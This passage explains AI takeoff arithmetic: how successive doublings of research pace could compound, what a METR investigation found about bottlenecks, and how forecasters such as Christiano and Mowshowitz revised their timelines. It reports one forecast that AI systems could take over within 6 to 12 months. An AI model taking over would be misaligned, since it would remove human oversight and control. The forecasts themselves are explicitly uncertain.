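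Whether a doubled pace of progress leads to a fast takeoff depends on how much progress each further doubling takes. Suppose the next one takes two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which Anthropic now makes in 12 months. If every later doubling also takes two years' worth, the two after that take 6 months and 3 months, and the pace grows without limit within two years. If each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, the pace doubles once a year. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

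The report changed several forecasters' views. Christiano, long known for the slow-takeoff view, now predicts very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential speeds up make a large difference to timing.
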